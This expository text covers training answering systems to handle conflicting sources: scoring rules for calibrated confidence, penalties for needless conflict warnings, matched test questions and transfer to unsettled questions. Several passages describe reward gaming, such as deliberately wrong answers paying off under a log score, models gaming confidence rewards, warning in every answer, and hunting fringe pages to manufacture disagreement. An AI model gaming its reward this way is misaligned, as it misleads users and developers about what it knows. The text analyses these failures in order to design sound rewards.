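*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes an answering system that scores documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. A criterion gets more weight when the documents differ more on it, but that doesn't make it better at predicting which document is right. According to the paper, consistency can favour a false majority. It contributed only 2.1% to accuracy in the paper's tests, so dropping it would reduce accuracy only slightly. The system uses these scores only for factual conflicts. When facts have changed over time, it gives priority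 to the latest source and mentions the change, and for differences of opinion it presents every view with its source.

To test whether a model defers to famous publishers, developers could swap the publishers' names on two conflicting pages and leave the text alone. The swap may reasonably affect the answer if one publisher has a better record on that kind of fact, but it shouldn't outweigh clear evidence in the text, such as a correction that explains the error in the earlier figure. Developers could also include training questions on which the less famous source is right, which would make fame a less useful shortcut.

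### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary correctness rewards teach a model to make good choices but not to report how sure it is. In the puzzle from Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, an ideal reasoner would be 57% sure that a key had stopped working after it failed twice. The models gave switching to the hammer a probability of 56% before reinforcement learning and 77% afterwards. Switching was the better choice, so the reward pushed them towards switching every time.

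A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that a scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward called RLCR that subtracts the Brier score from a mark for correctness:

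$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A right answer with 80% confidence scores 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.64. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The first term rises with *p*, so the model also does better by choosing the more likely answer.

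Suppose the evidence in the flood example gives 240 an 80% chance of being right. Answering "240" with 80% confidence has an expected reward of 0.64. Claiming certainty lowers this to 0.60, and claiming 50% confidence lowers it to 0.55. Answering "300" with an accurate 20% confidence has an expected reward of only 0.04.

The choice of scoring rule affects whether a model can gain by deliberately answering wrongly. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. With natural logarithms and the same mark for correctness, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The model would therefore do better to give the wrong answer whenever it was less than about 65% sure of its best one. Under the Brier version, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25, which is higher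 than the reward for the deliberately wrong answer.

Small changes to a proper scoring rule can undo its benefits. Pham and Tran deliberately score the notes in their system with an uneven version of the Brier score, which rewards useful facts more than it punishes errors. A useful note with a 50% chance of being true gets a stated confidence of 67%, while a minor note with the same chance gets 20%. These numbers may suit internal use, but a reader would take them as calibrated probabilities. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports models gaming confidence rewards on practical datasets.

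Stated confidence addresses false balance better than a fixed credit for reporting both sides. An answer can give both figures and say that 240 is 95% likely, or that the evidence is about even. But the scoring rule doesn't reward the model for naming the pages that disagree, so the developer would still need a rubric or a credit for that. Research reports also contain many claims, and a single confidence level for the whole report would give little information about any one of them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes a 2026 proposal that attaches a confidence to each sentence and scores it separately.

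### Penalising needless warnings

If a reward gives marks for reporting conflicts and doesn't penalise false alarms, the easiest strategy is to report a conflict in every answer. GPT-4 already invented reasons for a conflict in more than half of the cases where passages agreed, so such a reward could make this problem worse.

Matched questions can correct this. For each question with conflicting pages, the developer makes a copy in which the pages agree and everything else stays the same. In the flood example, the council's page would say 300 in the copy. Suppose that a justified warning earns 0.5 and a needless one costs 0.5, and that half of the questions have a conflict:

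| Habit | Pages conflict | Pages agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warns only about real conflicts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The question and topic are the same in both versions, so the model can only use the content of the pages to decide whether to warn. The size of the deduction for a needless warning determines how readily it should do so. With these values, a warning raises the expected reward when the model thinks a conflict is more than 50% likely. If the deduction were only 0.1, that threshold would fall to 17%. A developer might accept more false alarms about drug doses than about film release dates.

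The copies should include pages that only seem to disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints an example from Cattan and colleagues in which search results give the meaning of the name Apoorva as "unique", "quite new" and "not seen before". A model could wrongly report these as conflicting meanings.

*ARCagent* (2026), a system for clinical questions, applies the same principle without training. It uses a list of four subjects on which medical guidelines disagree. When a question touches one of them and the retrieved guidelines differ, the prompt requires the answer to attribute both positions. If the guidelines agree, the prompt notes the consensus instead. For other questions, the search ranks passages about known conflicts lower so the system doesn't raise them unasked. The list would presumably miss any new disagreement.

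Testing for false balance requires another kind of matched question, in which the pages conflict in both versions but the strength of the evidence differs. In one version, the council and an independent survey could both give 240 while an anonymous post gives 300. In the other, two equally careful surveys could disagree. The model should choose 240 in the first case and leave the matter open in the second. A fixed half point for reporting both figures is too much when the evidence is clear and too little when it isn't. The answer key therefore needs to include "unresolved" as a possible right answer that earns full marks.

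Checking each attributed claim against its source catches conflicts the model invents. It doesn't catch a model that searches for a fringe page just to have a disagreement to report. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a set of pages chosen before training. If the model can search freely, the reward could give credit only for conflicts the developer had identified in advance, or require the dissenting page to meet some minimum standard.

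### Questions without a known answer

Correctness marks, planted pages and scoring rules all require a known right answer. Developers can therefore train only on questions that someone can already settle, while users often want help with questions that are new or disputed. A model that learns to flag conflicts and judge reliability on the training questions may not do so on these.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Wei and colleagues trained their model only on CRAG, but its error rate also fell from 49–73% to 15–25% on three other sets of factual questions, all of which also had known answers. The preference training from Huang and colleagues carried over less well. It raised the average score by 5.9 points on two unseen sets, compared with 10.4 points on familiar ones, when measured against the untrained model with a similar reasoning prompt. Against the model with the page simply attached,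 the gains on the unseen sets were 2.7 and 0.4 points. Variety in training seems to help, since training on TriviaQA alone gave worse results on both unseen sets.

The puzzle experiments give some reason for optimism about generalisation. In runs where the model learned to switch tools, it usually did so for all nine rules tested, including one for which it had never tried the right tool during training. But these puzzles share one simple structure, whereas real cases can have little in common, such as a disputed nutrition finding and a wrong date on a film site.

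If every conflict in training has a correct answer, a model may also learn to choose one when the evidence doesn't justify a choice. EchoSpec partly addresses this by removing the evidence for some answers, so that declining is correct. Its Qwen agent distinguished the two cases only weakly, declining 37.6% of the time when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available. The Llama version did better, at 52.5% and 25.0%.

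Developers can measure transfer in stages. They can first test the model on conflicts in subjects kept out of training, such as medicine for a model trained on sport and geography. They can then use questions that were open when the sources were published and have since been settled. For example, the model would see only the first week's reports of a flood, and the developer would score its stated confidence against the final count. The test questions should be newer than the model's training data, or the model may remember the outcome.

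Nobody can score an answer's correctness while the question remains disputed, but experts can judge whether the answer describes the main positions accurately, gives them suitable weight and admits what is unknown. The experts' views will influence their judgements, so a panel should include people from each side. Developers could also ask the model each question in opposite forms, such as whether a treatment works and whether it fails, and check that it describes the evidence the same way.
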